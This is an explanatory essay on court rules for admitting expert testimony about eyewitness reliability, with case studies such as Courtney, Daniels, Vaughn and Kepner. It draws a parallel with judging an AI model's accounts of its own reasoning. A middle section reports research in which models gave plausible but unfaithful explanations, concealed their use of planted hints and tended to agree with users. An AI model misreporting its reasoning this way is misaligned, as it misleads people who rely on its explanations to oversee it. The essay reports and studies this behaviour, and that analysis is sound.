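# Expert evidence on unreliable witnesses, and how much weight to give an AI system's account of its own reasoning

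## Witnesses, fact-finders and models that explain themselves

Expert evidence on witness reliability is testimony about what causes witnesses to make mistakes. The expert, usually a research psychologist who did not see the crime and may never have met the witness, tells the jury how conditions such as poor light or a carelessly run police lineup can affect memory. American courts disagree about whether jurors should hear this testimony. People who rely on artificial intelligence (AI) now face a choice that looks similar. An AI system can explain why it gave an answer, and an auditor, meaning a person or body that examines such systems and reports on them, can say how far such explanations should be believed.

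In both settings, a person or body that lawyers call the fact-finder has to decide what happened. In court this is the jury, or the judge where there is no jury. The term also fits a hospital board that must decide whether to believe an AI system's account of why it ranked one patient above another. The fact-finder hears a confident statement but cannot check it directly, because jurors have no access to the witness's memory and the board has no readable record of the computation behind the ranking. Hearing an expert might help the fact-finder tell reliable statements from unreliable ones, or it might just make the fact-finder doubt everything. The comparison between witnesses and AI systems is an inference that none of the courts, committees or researchers named below draws.

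### Admissibility, weight and the expert witness

Lawyers distinguish the admissibility of evidence from its weight. Admissibility is a yes-or-no decision by the judge about whether the fact-finder may consider the evidence at all. Weight is how much the admitted evidence should change the fact-finder's mind. The official notes to the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the federal rule on experts, give the example of an expert who has a sufficient basis for an opinion but has not read every study on the subject. The unread studies affect only the weight of the opinion, so the jury hears the expert and the other side can point out what the expert missed. Whether the basis was sufficient is a question of admissibility, which the judge must decide. Many federal judges had been leaving that question to juries, and the committee that drafts the rule amended it in 2023 partly to stop them.

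An ordinary witness reports what he or she saw or heard, while an expert witness brings knowledge that most people lack. The notes borrow an illustration from a Tennessee case: anyone with the relevant experience may testify that a stain looked like blood, but only an expert may testify that bruising around the eyes indicates a fractured skull. Experts usually give opinions about the case at hand, but they may instead teach the jury general principles, such as how blood clots, and leave the jurors to apply them. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), a chapter in the handbook on science for American federal judges, supports this second approach for expert testimony about eyewitnesses. It says that science can estimate how accurate witnesses are under known conditions, but it discourages experts from giving a number for any particular witness's accuracy.

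Rule 702 requires the party offering an expert to show the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's specialised knowledge will help the fact-finder, the testimony rests on enough facts or data, the principles and methods behind it are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The expert must also be qualified by training or experience. For evidence about eyewitnesses, the requirement of help needs the closest attention, because jurors have memories of their own and may think they know how memory works. The committee that wrote the original rule adopted a test from a 1952 law review article, which asks whether an untrained person could decide the issue intelligently "and to the best possible degree" without an expert. Read literally, this test favours admitting expert testimony, since jurors who judge witnesses fairly well unaided might still judge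 them better with help. The 2023 notes in the U.S. Code support the same reading and criticise courts that had required testimony to "appreciably" help.

An older test comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Frye v. United States* (1923). The defendant in a murder trial had taken a deception test based on blood pressure. The theory was that lying takes effort, which raises blood pressure, while telling the truth does not. His lawyer asked to have the scientist who ran the test tell the jury the result, then offered to have the test repeated in front of the jurors. The judge refused both. The appeal court agreed, because the technique had not "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The case that gave American courts their best-known standard for scientific evidence was therefore about expert evidence on whether to believe someone. Federal and state courts widely adopted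 the general acceptance test, and some states, including New York and Illinois, still use it.

The Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects. As the National Academies explain in *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), another chapter of the judges' handbook, a judge applying *Frye* could largely rely on how many scientists accepted the technique. *Daubert* made the judge a gatekeeper who must personally find the evidence reliable, and Chief Justice Rehnquist complained that this would turn judges into amateur scientists. The Court suggested five things to consider: whether the technique can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and, as under *Frye*, its general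 acceptance. The list is flexible, and in 1999 the Court extended the gatekeeping duty to experts whose knowledge is technical or practical rather than scientific.

### Honest, confident and mistaken

Eyewitness identification, in which a witness picks out a stranger from memory, is the leading example of the difficulty because eyewitness reports of crimes, according to the National Academies, rarely involve deceit. The errors come from vision and memory, and the witness's candour and confidence make them harder to notice. A juror who watches for signs of lying will therefore find none, and may take that as a reason to believe the witness.

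The guide works through the case of Uriah Courtney. In November 2004 a man attacked a 16-year-old girl who was walking in Lemon Grove, California. She fought him off, and a passing driver saw his face. The police had no leads until someone reported a truck like one the girl had noticed before the attack. The truck belonged to Courtney's stepfather. Officers showed the girl six photographs, and the Innocence Center's *Uriah Courtney* records her answer as "Not sure, but the most similar is number 4." She put her confidence at 60%. The driver picked Courtney too.

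The photo array was poor evidence even before anyone chose from it. Both witnesses had described a man with a goatee. Only two of the other five men had any facial hair, and Courtney's goatee was the most conspicuous. The officer in charge knew which man was the suspect and could have revealed this unintentionally. The driver and Courtney were of different races, and people generally find faces of another race harder to tell apart.

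At the trial, the girl testified that she would never forget what her attacker looked like. The driver was also certain. Courtney's boss and a coworker testified that he was at a demolition job that day, and pay records supported them. The jury still convicted him, and the judge imposed a life sentence. After he had served eight years, new DNA tests on the girl's clothing excluded him and matched a convicted felon who lived near the scene and looked like him. Courtney left prison in 2013. The girl had become more confident between seeing the photographs and testifying, although she had not gained a better view of her attacker.

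An expert could have explained each of those weaknesses to the jury without giving an opinion on whether the girl was right. No one can know whether the jurors would then have voted differently.

There are many cases like Courtney's. DNA tests have cleared more than 375 people in the United States after conviction, and mistaken eyewitnesses had helped to convict about 70% of them. *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* (Helm and Chen, 2025) cites a wider register of exonerations, in which the share was 27% (995 of 3,676) in May 2025. The share is probably higher in the DNA cases because many of the crimes that DNA can settle are attacks by strangers, in which the only dispute is who the attacker was. Neither figure measures how often witnesses are wrong, because exonerations include only the mistakes that came to light and nobody knows how many identifications the police conduct.

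The experiments do establish that confidence persuades. *Does Eyewitness Confidence Calibration Vary by Target Race?* describes a study in which Cutler, Penrod and Stuve varied ten factors that affect the accuracy of identifications. Only the witness's confidence consistently influenced the mock jurors. Helm and Chen showed 487 American adults recordings of real people who had just watched a staged video of a theft and were identifying the thief. The viewers correctly judged 78% of the accurate identifications but only 63% of the false ones, so they believed more than a third of the mistakes.

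Jurors may still have reason to consider a witness's confidence. Helm and Chen also report averages from 15 studies, in which identifications were about 80% correct when the witness was 50–60% confident and above 95% correct when the witness was almost certain. Those averages hold for fair lineups and for confidence at the time of the first choice. Even under those conditions, the evidence is unsettled. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* describes a more realistic test, with children and adults, in which high confidence did not predict accuracy. *European exonerations* summarises Mickes and Wixted's argument that memory is less to blame than a legal system that fails to preserve the witness's first response and prefers later, rehearsed ones. Courtney's case fits their argument well, because the girl's "not sure" was better evidence than the trial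 testimony, even though the testimony sounded better.

### What a language model can say about itself

A language model is a computer program that developers train on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. More training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. It writes its answers a fragment at a time, calculating each one from a very large set of numbers. Specialists can trace parts of that calculation, with difficulty. For everyone else, it is easier to ask the model how it reached its answer. The model will readily reply, and its reply may be any of three things.

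A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Everything the model has written feeds into what it writes next, so a trace can help produce the answer. The model can also reach its answer without relying on the trace.

A self-explanation, in the narrow sense, is a model's reply when someone asks why it gave an answer. Because the reply comes after the answer, it cannot have influenced that answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, also use "self-explanation" for traces, but the difference in timing justifies separate names. Both kinds of explanation call for caution because, on their account, a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about how that process ran.

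The last kind is a report of an internal state, such as a model's statement that it is unsure or that it is thinking about a certain idea. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that conversation alone cannot distinguish introspection from confabulation, an invented account given without intent to deceive. So Lindsey planted the internal representation of a known concept in a model and asked the model about its state. In some conditions, the models detected the concept and named it correctly, which is evidence against the claim that models have no access at all to their own workings. Other results are mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one experiment in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, and another in which a model's judgements about grammar matched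 its own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

The courtroom comparison is imperfect here, because a witness who picks photograph number 4 is making a statement about the world, while a model's self-explanation is about the model itself. The closest equivalent in Courtney's case is the girl's 60% confidence in her choice, or the reasons she might have given for it. The National Academies regard witnesses' statements about their own accuracy as "naturally suspect".

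### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers judge explanations by two standards that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds to a reader.

Suppose a model receives a quiz that begins with worked examples, and the right answer in every example is option A. The next question asks for the capital of Australia, and option A is Sydney. The model chooses Sydney and explains that it is the country's largest city and its commercial centre. This is plausible to a reader who does not know that the capital is Canberra. If the run of As produced the choice, the explanation is also unfaithful, because it omits the pattern. If the model had really chosen Sydney for its size, the same explanation would be faithful, though the answer would still be wrong. A reader cannot tell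 which happened from the explanation alone, but might find out by changing the order of the options in the examples and asking again.

*Agentic Large Language Models* recounts a 2023 experiment in which models fell into the trap in the example by following the same kind of pattern. When other researchers planted hints about the answer, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their traces.

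There are reasons to expect models' explanations to be more plausible than faithful. Developers train models to be coherent and helpful, and models tend to agree with the people they are talking to, so their explanations often match what the reader already believes. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gave an early warning that demand for user-friendly explanations may make them more convincing but less faithful. Readers are poorly protected against such explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

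DNA tests can show that an eyewitness was wrong, but there is usually no equivalent test for a model's explanation of its own answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) note in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that the truth about what drove a model's answer is inaccessible, so researchers must rely on indirect checks. The results of their own checks varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. A fact-finder who knows only that "AI explanations are unreliable" therefore knows little about how reliable a particular explanation is.

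The fact-finder could refuse to consider a model's account of its own reasoning, as a judge might exclude a piece of evidence. The fact-finder could also consider the account but discount it, and then someone has to say by how much, and whether an auditor's guidance makes the discount more accurate or merely larger. We can learn from judges, who have argued for decades about the same problem with eyewitnesses, and from psychologists, who have tested some of the judges' assumptions on mock jurors. None of this depends on whether models are conscious, because a model's account of how it reached an answer can be right or wrong either way, just as a fault code on a car's dashboard can be right or wrong about the engine.

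## Which American courts admit experts on eyewitness reliability, and why

Juries usually hear the eyewitness, so courts disagree only about whether to admit the expert. If the comparison with AI holds, the matching question is whether to listen to an auditor of the model, which is separate from whether to listen to the model itself.

The trial judge decides whether the expert may testify. If the losing side appeals, the higher court usually asks only whether the judge abused his or her discretion, by applying the wrong law or making a choice that no reasonable judge would make. Two appeal courts can therefore both say that they leave the decision to the trial judge, even though one sometimes overturns a ruling that excluded an expert and the other never does.

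### Disfavour in the Eleventh Circuit

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, is the least receptive to such experts. Its position goes back to *United States v. Thevis* (1982). The judges objected that such testimony would in effect let one party's witness comment on the credibility of the other party's witnesses, and they feared "a barrage of marginally relevant psychological evidence". They also thought jurors could manage without the expert, because cross-examination would bring out any problems of perception and memory, and jurors could use common sense to assess them.

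Research can test the claim about cross-examination and common sense, because it is a factual claim. The objection to one side's expert commenting on the other side's witnesses is about who should judge credibility, so it would still apply even if every juror misunderstood memory.

Two later decisions, in 1984 and 1992, turned *Thevis* into a rule of per se exclusion, which bars the evidence in every case. After the Supreme Court decided *Daubert*, a defendant argued in *United States v. Smith* (1997) that the new standard had made experts easier to admit. The Eleventh Circuit replied that *Thevis* had only upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony after examining it. That was consistent with *Daubert*, so the court did not need to decide whether the per se rule had survived. It acknowledged that other courts were becoming more receptive to such experts, but kept what it called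 its "attitude of disfavor".

Judges still decide cases on that view. In *United States v. Daniels* (2024), Judge Marcus upheld the conviction of Thomas Daniels for a robbery in a Florida tow yard, where a gunman shot two men and drove off in their car. Police showed both victims photographs in hospital. One hesitated between two men and chose neither, while the other picked Daniels immediately. The defence wanted a psychologist, Nadja Schreiber Compo, to testify that the victims had seen the gunman in poor conditions, that he wore a hood, and that people are less reliable at identifying someone of another race. She would also have criticised the police for not recording the procedure and for giving incomplete instructions.

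The trial judge decided that the expert's testimony would not help the jury. Daniels asked the appeal court to follow the Second and Sixth Circuits, which have stressed the value of such experts, but Marcus answered that a panel of judges must follow earlier panels until the full court or the Supreme Court overrules them. He also noted that, in place of expert testimony, the jury had received standard instructions to which the trial judge had added questions about race, attention, lighting and the hood. It had also heard Daniels's lawyer bring out in cross-examination that it was night and that one victim could not remember everything.

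There was plenty of other evidence against Daniels. The day after the shooting, a man sold the victims' jewellery at a pawnshop and showed a licence in Daniels's name. A detective who had known Daniels for years recognised him on the tow yard's video. Contacts in a phone left at the scene matched names and numbers that Daniels later saved in the prison phone system. An expert on memory would probably not have prevented his conviction, so the case is a poor test of how much excluding such an expert harms a defendant whose conviction rests on an eyewitness alone.

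Lawyers disagree about whether the Eleventh Circuit still has a per se rule excluding experts on eyewitness reliability. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Cone (2017) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case of Quantrell Grace, whom a jury had convicted of robbing a pizza delivery driver at gunpoint. Cone argued that the Eleventh Circuit is the only federal circuit that excludes these experts automatically. Francisco, Cronan and Shanker replied for the government in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* that *Smith* had left the question open, and that Grace's trial judge had reviewed the cross-examinations in detail before deciding that the jury needed no expert. The National Academies also report that the circuit still maintains its per se approach, as Cone argued.

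The opinions support something in between. Neither *Smith* nor *Daniels* requires a trial judge to exclude the expert, but a judge who examines the testimony and excludes it is unlikely to be reversed on appeal. A judge's discretion to admit it is less certain, because the stricter decisions from 1984 and 1992 may still stand.

Judge Rosemary Barkett of the Eleventh Circuit had attacked this arrangement in her dissent in *United States v. Owens* (2012). The full court had declined to rehear the appeal of Dwight Owens, who was convicted of armed robbery after the victims picked him out of a set of photographs. Barkett noted that the court would review a trial judge's exclusion of lie-detector evidence, which courts and scientists widely distrust, but not the exclusion of an expert on memory. Researchers had published more than two thousand studies of eyewitness memory in the thirty years since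 *Thevis*, and she thought those studies had disproved its premise.

Barkett mainly criticized the faith in cross-examination. A lawyer can only draw out what a witness knows, and witnesses often do not know what influenced them. If an officer unintentionally signals which photograph shows the suspect, as could have happened in Uriah Courtney's case, the officer and the witness may both fail to notice, and no question will uncover it. Barkett cited an experiment in which 201 mock jurors judged the identifications of 42 eyewitnesses. Only 27% of the jurors could spot the mistaken identifications even when the cross-examining lawyer used leading questions, compared with 14% when the lawyer did not.

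Barkett answered the argument from common sense with a point from the Seventh Circuit. Jurors know from daily life that memory is fallible, but research can show "how fallible, and thus how deeply any given identification should be discounted". The expert therefore helps jurors decide how much weight to give an identification. Barkett left the other objection in *Thevis*, about commenting on an opponent's witnesses, largely unanswered.

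### What "the judge's discretion" covers

Almost everywhere else, the trial judge decides case by case. Barkett relied on a 2011 survey that found that only Kansas, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oregon and Pennsylvania excluded such testimony per se. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court ended its ban in *Commonwealth v. Walker* (2014). The court counted forty-four states and the District of Columbia that left the decision to the trial judge, as did every federal circuit that had considered the question, except possibly the Eleventh. Justice May used the same count when he reviewed the law for the Iowa Supreme Court in *State v. Kepner* (2025).

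The 2011 list is out of date in other ways too. Oregon's Supreme Court revised its rules on eyewitness evidence in 2012, basing them on the science, and Louisiana passed a statute on experts in 2019. Anyone relying on the listing for Kansas or Nebraska should first check for later decisions. Albright and Garrett surveyed rulings in all fifty states for *The Law and Science of Eyewitness Evidence* (2022) and found that state courts were increasingly using research on memory. Citing the survey's appendix of leading state cases, the National Academies conclude that most state courts now let the trial judge admit these experts, and may find it an error to exclude one who would have played an important part in educating the jury.

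Counts of the states with a per se rule against this testimony depend on how the cases are read, since a string of decisions upholding exclusion can look like either a ban or the ordinary use of discretion. In 1998 the Iowa Supreme Court said it had found no state but Iowa with such a rule. That same year the Florida Supreme Court listed Oregon, Nebraska, Kansas, Louisiana and Tennessee, according to Dillickrath's *Expert Testimony on Eyewitness Identification* (2001).

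The case for discretion is that an expert's usefulness depends on the facts. Research on how well people recognise faces of another race helps a jury only when the victim and the suspect are of different races. Francisco and colleagues collected the factors that federal judges consider. An expert is more likely to be useful if the witness was under stress, made the identification after a long delay, or had talked to other witnesses in a way that might have influenced the choice. Judges also consider whether cross-examination or a jury instruction would make the same point, and whether there is other evidence against the defendant, such as a second eyewitness.

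The standard is so loose that the circuits sharing it apply it differently. The Eighth Circuit has said that it is "especially hesitant" to fault a judge for excluding an expert unless the prosecution had nothing but uncorroborated eyewitnesses. The Third Circuit is less deferential. In 2006 it reversed a judge who had let an expert discuss only some of the problems with an identification, because the expert was the defendant's only way to present a critical part of his case. In 2007 the Sixth Circuit held that excluding a defence expert had violated the Constitution, because without the expert the jurors had only the defence lawyer's word that the identification was unreliable. The National Academies also describe *United States v. Nolan*, in which the Second Circuit found a lawyer's work inadequate because he had not called an eyewitness expert, a kind of witness that a judge in Florida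 may routinely refuse to hear.

Dillickrath argued in 2001 that leaving the decision to trial judges often meant excluding the expert. Appeal courts in many places had never reversed a judge for keeping an expert out, so trial judges could infer that excluding one was safe. He admitted that his argument had a weakness, because appeal courts seldom see the cases in which the judge let the expert testify. If the defendant is acquitted there is no appeal, and if he is convicted he will not complain that the court heard his own expert. The published opinions therefore make judges look more hostile to these experts than they are. He also thought that admitting the experts in most cases would make the prosecution's burden untenable and cause "a rash of unjust acquittals", but he offered no data to support this prediction.

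The Supreme Court has not imposed a common rule on admitting these experts. Its decisions on eyewitnesses mostly concern suggestive police procedures and the right to a lawyer at a lineup. In *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012), it held that the Constitution does not require judges to screen an identification for reliability when the police did not arrange the suggestive circumstances. It mentioned expert testimony and jury instructions among the remaining safeguards but did not require either.

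### Making the expert depend on corroboration

Some courts have first asked how strong the rest of the prosecution's case is. They reasoned that a defendant needs the expert only when there is little corroboration, meaning other evidence that supports what the witness says. Georgia's Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that a trial judge may not exclude the expert if the identification is essential to the case and nothing corroborates it. New York's courts, by contrast, used corroboration mainly as a reason to exclude experts.

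The New York rule grew out of a decision that favoured the defence, *People v. LeGrand* (2007). The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held that the trial judge should have admitted expert testimony on how well a witness's confidence predicts accuracy, how that confidence changes, and how information received after a crime affects memory. The court asked whether each topic was relevant to the identification, generally accepted by scientists, and beyond what an average juror knows, and whether the expert was qualified. It also noted that there was little or no corroborating evidence against LeGrand.

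In *People v. Santiago* (2011), the same court turned that remark into a threshold test, stating that expert testimony is "unnecessary" when sufficient evidence corroborates the identification. A judge would look for corroboration first and consider the questions about the science only if there was not enough.

The rule is appealing because experts take time and cost money, and they matter most when no other evidence supports the eyewitness. If the police find a robber's fingerprints on the safe and the stolen cash under his bed, expert testimony about memory is unlikely to change the verdict. But the rule requires the judge to decide how convincing the prosecution's evidence is, which is the jury's job. The other evidence also doesn't affect whether an expert can tell jurors something useful about an eyewitness.

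Corroborating evidence can also be wrong. Courtney was innocent, but a judge applying *Santiago* in his case could have counted the second eyewitness and the stepfather's truck as support for the girl's identification and excluded the expert.

New York dropped its corroboration test for experts on eyewitness reliability in November 2024, in a case about a robbery at a Brooklyn warehouse. A man wearing a badge and a plain brown sweatshirt had taken $3,000 at gunpoint. Four days later, one of the victims saw two men walk past, recognised them as the robbers and stopped a police car. The officers arrested one of the men, David Vaughn, who was wearing a brown sweatshirt. Security cameras had recorded the robbery, but the footage was not clear enough to show the robbers' faces. An appeal court upheld Vaughn's conviction, reasoning that there was enough corroboration for the trial judge to limit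 the expert's testimony.

Judge Troutman (2024), in *People v Vaughn*, rejected that reasoning. A judge may still consider corroboration, but must not admit or exclude the expert solely because of how much there is, or require a lack of it before considering anything else. The judge should weigh how much the testimony would help the jury against the risks of delay, unfair prejudice and confusion, as with other evidence. Troutman wrote that courts had misinterpreted *LeGrand*, which was mainly about whether the science was generally accepted, and told them not to follow *Santiago*. *Santiago* was the Court of Appeals' own decision, so the court was correcting a misunderstanding it had helped to create.

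Vaughn lost anyway. About two weeks before the trial, the judge's office had emailed to ask whether the defence wanted an expert on cross-race identification, because the victims were Asian and the robber was Black. Vaughn's lawyer replied that he "may intend" to call one. On the third day of testimony, he asked for an expert on that topic and ten others, including stress, disguises and fading memory, but had nothing in writing. When the judge asked for precedents showing that scientists generally accepted the findings, he had none. She allowed the expert to discuss only cross-race identification, and said she would have postponed jury selection for a proper hearing if he had asked in time.

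The lawyer never supplied the listed precedents. Troutman pointed out that one of them, *LeGrand*, had already established that the link between confidence and accuracy was a proper subject for expert testimony. Vaughn was sentenced to twenty years to life. The Court of Appeals held that the trial judge had acted within her discretion in refusing such a late and unsupported request.

Louisiana has moved towards the kind of restriction that New York removed. A 2019 bill would have let trial judges decide whether to admit eyewitness experts, but senators added a bar on such experts whenever physical or scientific evidence corroborates the identification, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *House Summary of Senate Amendments* (2019). The law, as last amended in 2024, keeps the bar and forbids any expert who does testify from saying whether the identification is accurate. A second eyewitness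 seems not to count as corroboration, because the evidence must be physical or scientific. The law does not specify how strong the physical evidence must be, and a prosecutor might argue that a matching sweatshirt is enough.

### Instructions in place of an expert

A judge who thinks jurors need the information can also give it to them directly. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the First Circuit held that a trial judge may "provide this information through instructions rather than through dueling experts". Jury instructions are a judge's directions to jurors about the law and how to approach the evidence. They cost the defendant nothing, and jurors do not have to choose between psychologists hired by the two sides.

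How well jury instructions substitute for expert testimony depends on what they contain. Most federal courts still use instructions based on a 1972 decision, *United States v. Telfaire*, which predates most of the research. Judges using them tell jurors to consider the circumstances of the identification, how long after the crime it took place, and any occasion on which the witness failed to identify the defendant. Seventeen states have gone further. In Massachusetts, for example, the judge tells jurors that the mind does not work like a video recorder, that a confident witness may be mistaken, and that seeing the same person in several identification procedures may increase the risk of error.

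The instruction in *Daniels* shows how little jurors can learn from the older kind. The judge suggested nine questions for jurors to ask themselves, none of which concerned the witness's confidence. One was "Were the witness and the person of different races?" A juror who did not already know why race matters would not have learned it from the question.

In Quantrell Grace's case, the defence asked for seven and a half pages of instructions setting out the problems research had found. The judge declined and added one question to the standard list. The Eleventh Circuit considered this sufficient because Grace's lawyer could raise other questions in closing argument. Without an expert or instructions setting out the findings, the lawyer had to argue from research the jury had never heard about.

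Judge Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit has suggested a compromise. As Dillickrath describes it, the trial judge would tell the jury, without waiting for a request, what can make an identification unreliable. Jurors would learn what an expert would have told them without either side hiring one, but judges would have to keep up with the science. Experiments are needed to show whether instructions or experts improve jurors' judgement, but courts have mostly assumed an answer.

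### *State v. Kepner* and ordinary admission

In November 2025 Iowa went beyond leaving the admission of these experts to the judge's discretion, in a case about two charges of indecent exposure. On 30 March 2022 a woman the court calls K.W. reported that a stranger in the next car had exposed himself to her outside a supermarket in Boone. Six days later another woman, E.P., reported the same thing outside a gym. Both described an older silver car. E.P. and the gym's owner tried to read its number plate and came up with two different numbers, neither of which matched a real plate. The police noticed that a similar number belonged to a silver Toyota registered to Pat Kepner.

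A detective assembled six photographs and showed them to both women. E.P. pointed to Kepner, but K.W. could not pick anyone. The detective then went to Kepner's home and talked to him with a body camera running. When the detective showed the women the footage, each said that the man in it was the man she had seen. At the trial, about a year and a half after the incidents, the prosecutor asked each woman whether she had any doubt. Both said they had none, although K.W. had not recognised Kepner among the photographs.

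Kepner's lawyer wanted Kim MacLin, a psychologist who studies memory in legal settings, to testify. With the jury out of the room, MacLin described the testimony she would give. She said that a photo lineup tests the witness's memory, and that the result depends on how the police design and run it. If the suspect's picture comes from a different source than the others, a small difference may draw the witness's eye, and the witness may mistake that for recognition. The officer should tell the witness that the investigation will continue whatever the witness says, and that clearing innocent people is as important as identifying guilty ones. Witnesses who aren't told this "become choosers", because they assume that the police already have the right man and that they ought to find him.

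MacLin also said that the officer who shows the photographs should not know which one shows the suspect. An officer who seems pleased with a choice can make the witness more confident in it. Confidence also tends to grow with each round of questioning and each repeated identification up to the trial, but accuracy does not.

Several of these points applied to the case. Kepner's photograph came from the state's transport department and the other five came from the county jail, although the police had altered the backgrounds to make them look alike. The women had seen Kepner again on video, where he was plainly the man under investigation. But MacLin did not connect her points to the case or name Kepner, the women or the officers, and she left the jurors to decide whether her principles applied.

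The trial judge excluded all of MacLin's evidence. She would not have commented directly on whether the women were credible, but she would have done so "indirectly", which the judge thought an expert could not do either. The judge left the relation between confidence and accuracy to the jury. The judge considered letting MacLin describe good practice with photographs but decided that this could not be separated from the rest of her evidence. The jury convicted Kepner on both counts, and a lower appeal court upheld the result.

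The Iowa Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Justice May held that general testimony of this kind should "ordinarily" be admitted whenever the prosecution relies, even partly, on an eyewitness identification made in a criminal investigation. Under plain discretion, a trial judge may admit or exclude the expert, but an Iowa judge who excludes one now needs a reason specific to the case. For example, research on identifying strangers might not help if the witness and the defendant already knew each other.

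In 1979, seven of the Iowa Supreme Court's nine justices held that the reliability of eyewitness testimony was not a proper subject for an expert, and said they could find no appeal court that had ruled otherwise. The court dropped that rule in 1998, partly because California and other states had since found that research on memory was "sufficiently beyond common experience" to help jurors. For almost three decades afterwards, it did not say how much discretion trial judges had.

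May answered the trial judge's concern about credibility by turning to the court's decisions on child abuse. Iowa does not let an expert say that a child is telling the truth, but an expert may explain why abused children in general often delay reporting or cannot remember dates. Jurors may have similar misconceptions about memory, and an expert can correct those too without saying whom to believe. This is also the best available answer to *Thevis*, because an expert who only describes how memory works has not commented on the other side's witness. The answer extends only to general testimony, however. In *Daniels*, Schreiber Compo proposed to discuss the conditions and police procedure in that case, and the Iowa court expressly left open whether it would admit testimony so specific.

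May also rejected the corroboration rule. MacLin could have helped the jury evaluate the two women's testimony whether or not other evidence supported it, and that was all Iowa's rule on experts required. The jury instructions had not made her testimony unnecessary either. They included the point that choosing someone from a group is generally more reliable than identifying a person presented alone, which was relevant to the body-camera footage. But these witnesses had no doubt, and the instructions contained no warning that a witness's confidence may be inflated or may not indicate accuracy.

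Justice Mansfield dissented. He agreed that MacLin should have testified, but he thought her absence had not prejudiced Kepner, meaning that it had not affected the fairness of the result. The supermarket's cameras had recorded a silver car with the same wrinkled plate, discoloured bumper and sagging rear as Kepner's. In a police interview that the jury saw, Kepner offered "everything but a direct denial". Mansfield also thought the set of photographs was a good one, and the jury already knew that K.W. had not picked anyone from it.

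The evidence about the car is strong and does not depend on anyone's memory for faces. The majority did not claim otherwise. But under Iowa law the court presumes that a wrongful exclusion harmed the defendant unless the record shows that it did not, and the prosecutor had made that hard to show. The prosecutor told the jurors at the start of the trial that hearing the two women say "That's the guy" was "all you will need", and told them at the end that the women's testimony alone was enough.

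The two opinions show that courts can sensibly consider corroboration when deciding whether wrongly excluding an expert affected the verdict. The evidence about Kepner's car had no bearing on whether MacLin could teach the jury something about memory, but it mattered a great deal to whether the verdict would have been the same if she had testified. Reasonable judges differed on that question. Mansfield's last worry was that the majority had set no clear limits, and he asked whether defendants would now request an expert in every case with a disputed identification.

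The table lists the competing rules. Discretion is by far the most common, and using instructions is one way to exercise it.

| Rule | Main reason | Leading case |
|---|---|---|
| A trial judge may safely exclude the expert in almost any case | The expert would comment on the other side's witnesses, and cross-examination, instructions and common sense are enough | *Thevis* (1982) and *Smith* (1997), which Judge Marcus followed in *Daniels* (Eleventh Circuit, 2024) |
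| The trial judge decides case by case | How much the expert would help depends on the facts | *Walker* (Pennsylvania, 2014) |
| The judge may give instructions instead | Jurors get the information without a contest between experts | *Jones* (First Circuit, 2012) |
| The expert is unnecessary if other evidence corroborates the identification | The risk of a wrongful conviction seems greatest when the eyewitness stands alone | *Santiago* (New York, 2011), until Judge Troutman rejected the rule in *Vaughn* (2024); Louisiana has a version in statute |
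| General testimony ordinarily comes in | Jurors may misunderstand memory, and an expert can correct this without judging the witness | *Kepner* (Iowa, 2025), by Justice May |

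## Other countries, other doubtful witnesses, and the ban on vouching

Iowa's Supreme Court and the Eleventh Circuit disagree about whether jurors already know enough to judge an eyewitness's memory. Courts in other common-law countries have faced the same question. England and Canada demand more of the expert than the American federal rule does, while Australia and New Zealand have moved closer to the federal rule.

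### England and Wales: a warning instead of an expert

The English test comes from *R v Turner (Terence)* (1974). Nobody doubted that Terence Turner had beaten his girlfriend to death with a hammer in a parked car in October 1973. He said he lost control when she told him that the child she was carrying was not his. His barrister wanted a psychiatrist to help the jury believe this account and understand why Turner had been provoked. The trial judge refused, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction.

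Lord Justice Lawton held that an expert may give the court scientific information that is likely to be outside a juror's experience. If jurors can reach their own conclusions without help, the expert is unnecessary, and an opinion "dressed up in scientific jargon" may make their task harder. Jurors may also wrongly think that impressive qualifications make an expert a better judge of normal human behaviour than they are. Lawton saw no need for a psychiatrist to explain that people in love can fly into a rage. There was also some reason to be cautious about the psychiatrist's report, which described Turner as even-tempered largely on the word of Turner, his family and his friends, although he had convictions for carrying an offensive weapon and for assault with intent to rob.

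This test is stricter than the American one from 1952 because it excludes the expert when jurors could manage alone, even if the expert would help them judge better.

English judges have taken a similar view of memory. In several appeals, the psychologist Martin Conway offered evidence that people have childhood amnesia for events before the age of about six or seven, so a detailed account of anything earlier should be treated as unreliable. The Court of Appeal accepted this once. According to the LCCSA's *R v (1) JH (2) TG (Deceased)* (2005), a note for London solicitors on the ruling, such evidence is admissible only in the most unusual circumstances, where a witness describes an early event in unrealistic detail. Otherwise jurors can normally judge from experience what people can remember.

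Later judges rejected Conway's evidence. In *R v H* (2011), a man convicted of abusing three stepsons argued in the Court of Appeal that the trial judge should have warned jurors that even an honest witness can have false memories of early childhood. Lord Justice Rix replied that the difficulty of recalling early childhood is "familiar to us all", and that the judge had already told the jury that time can play tricks on memory. He called Conway's evidence controversial and said it could have affected only two of the twenty-three counts.

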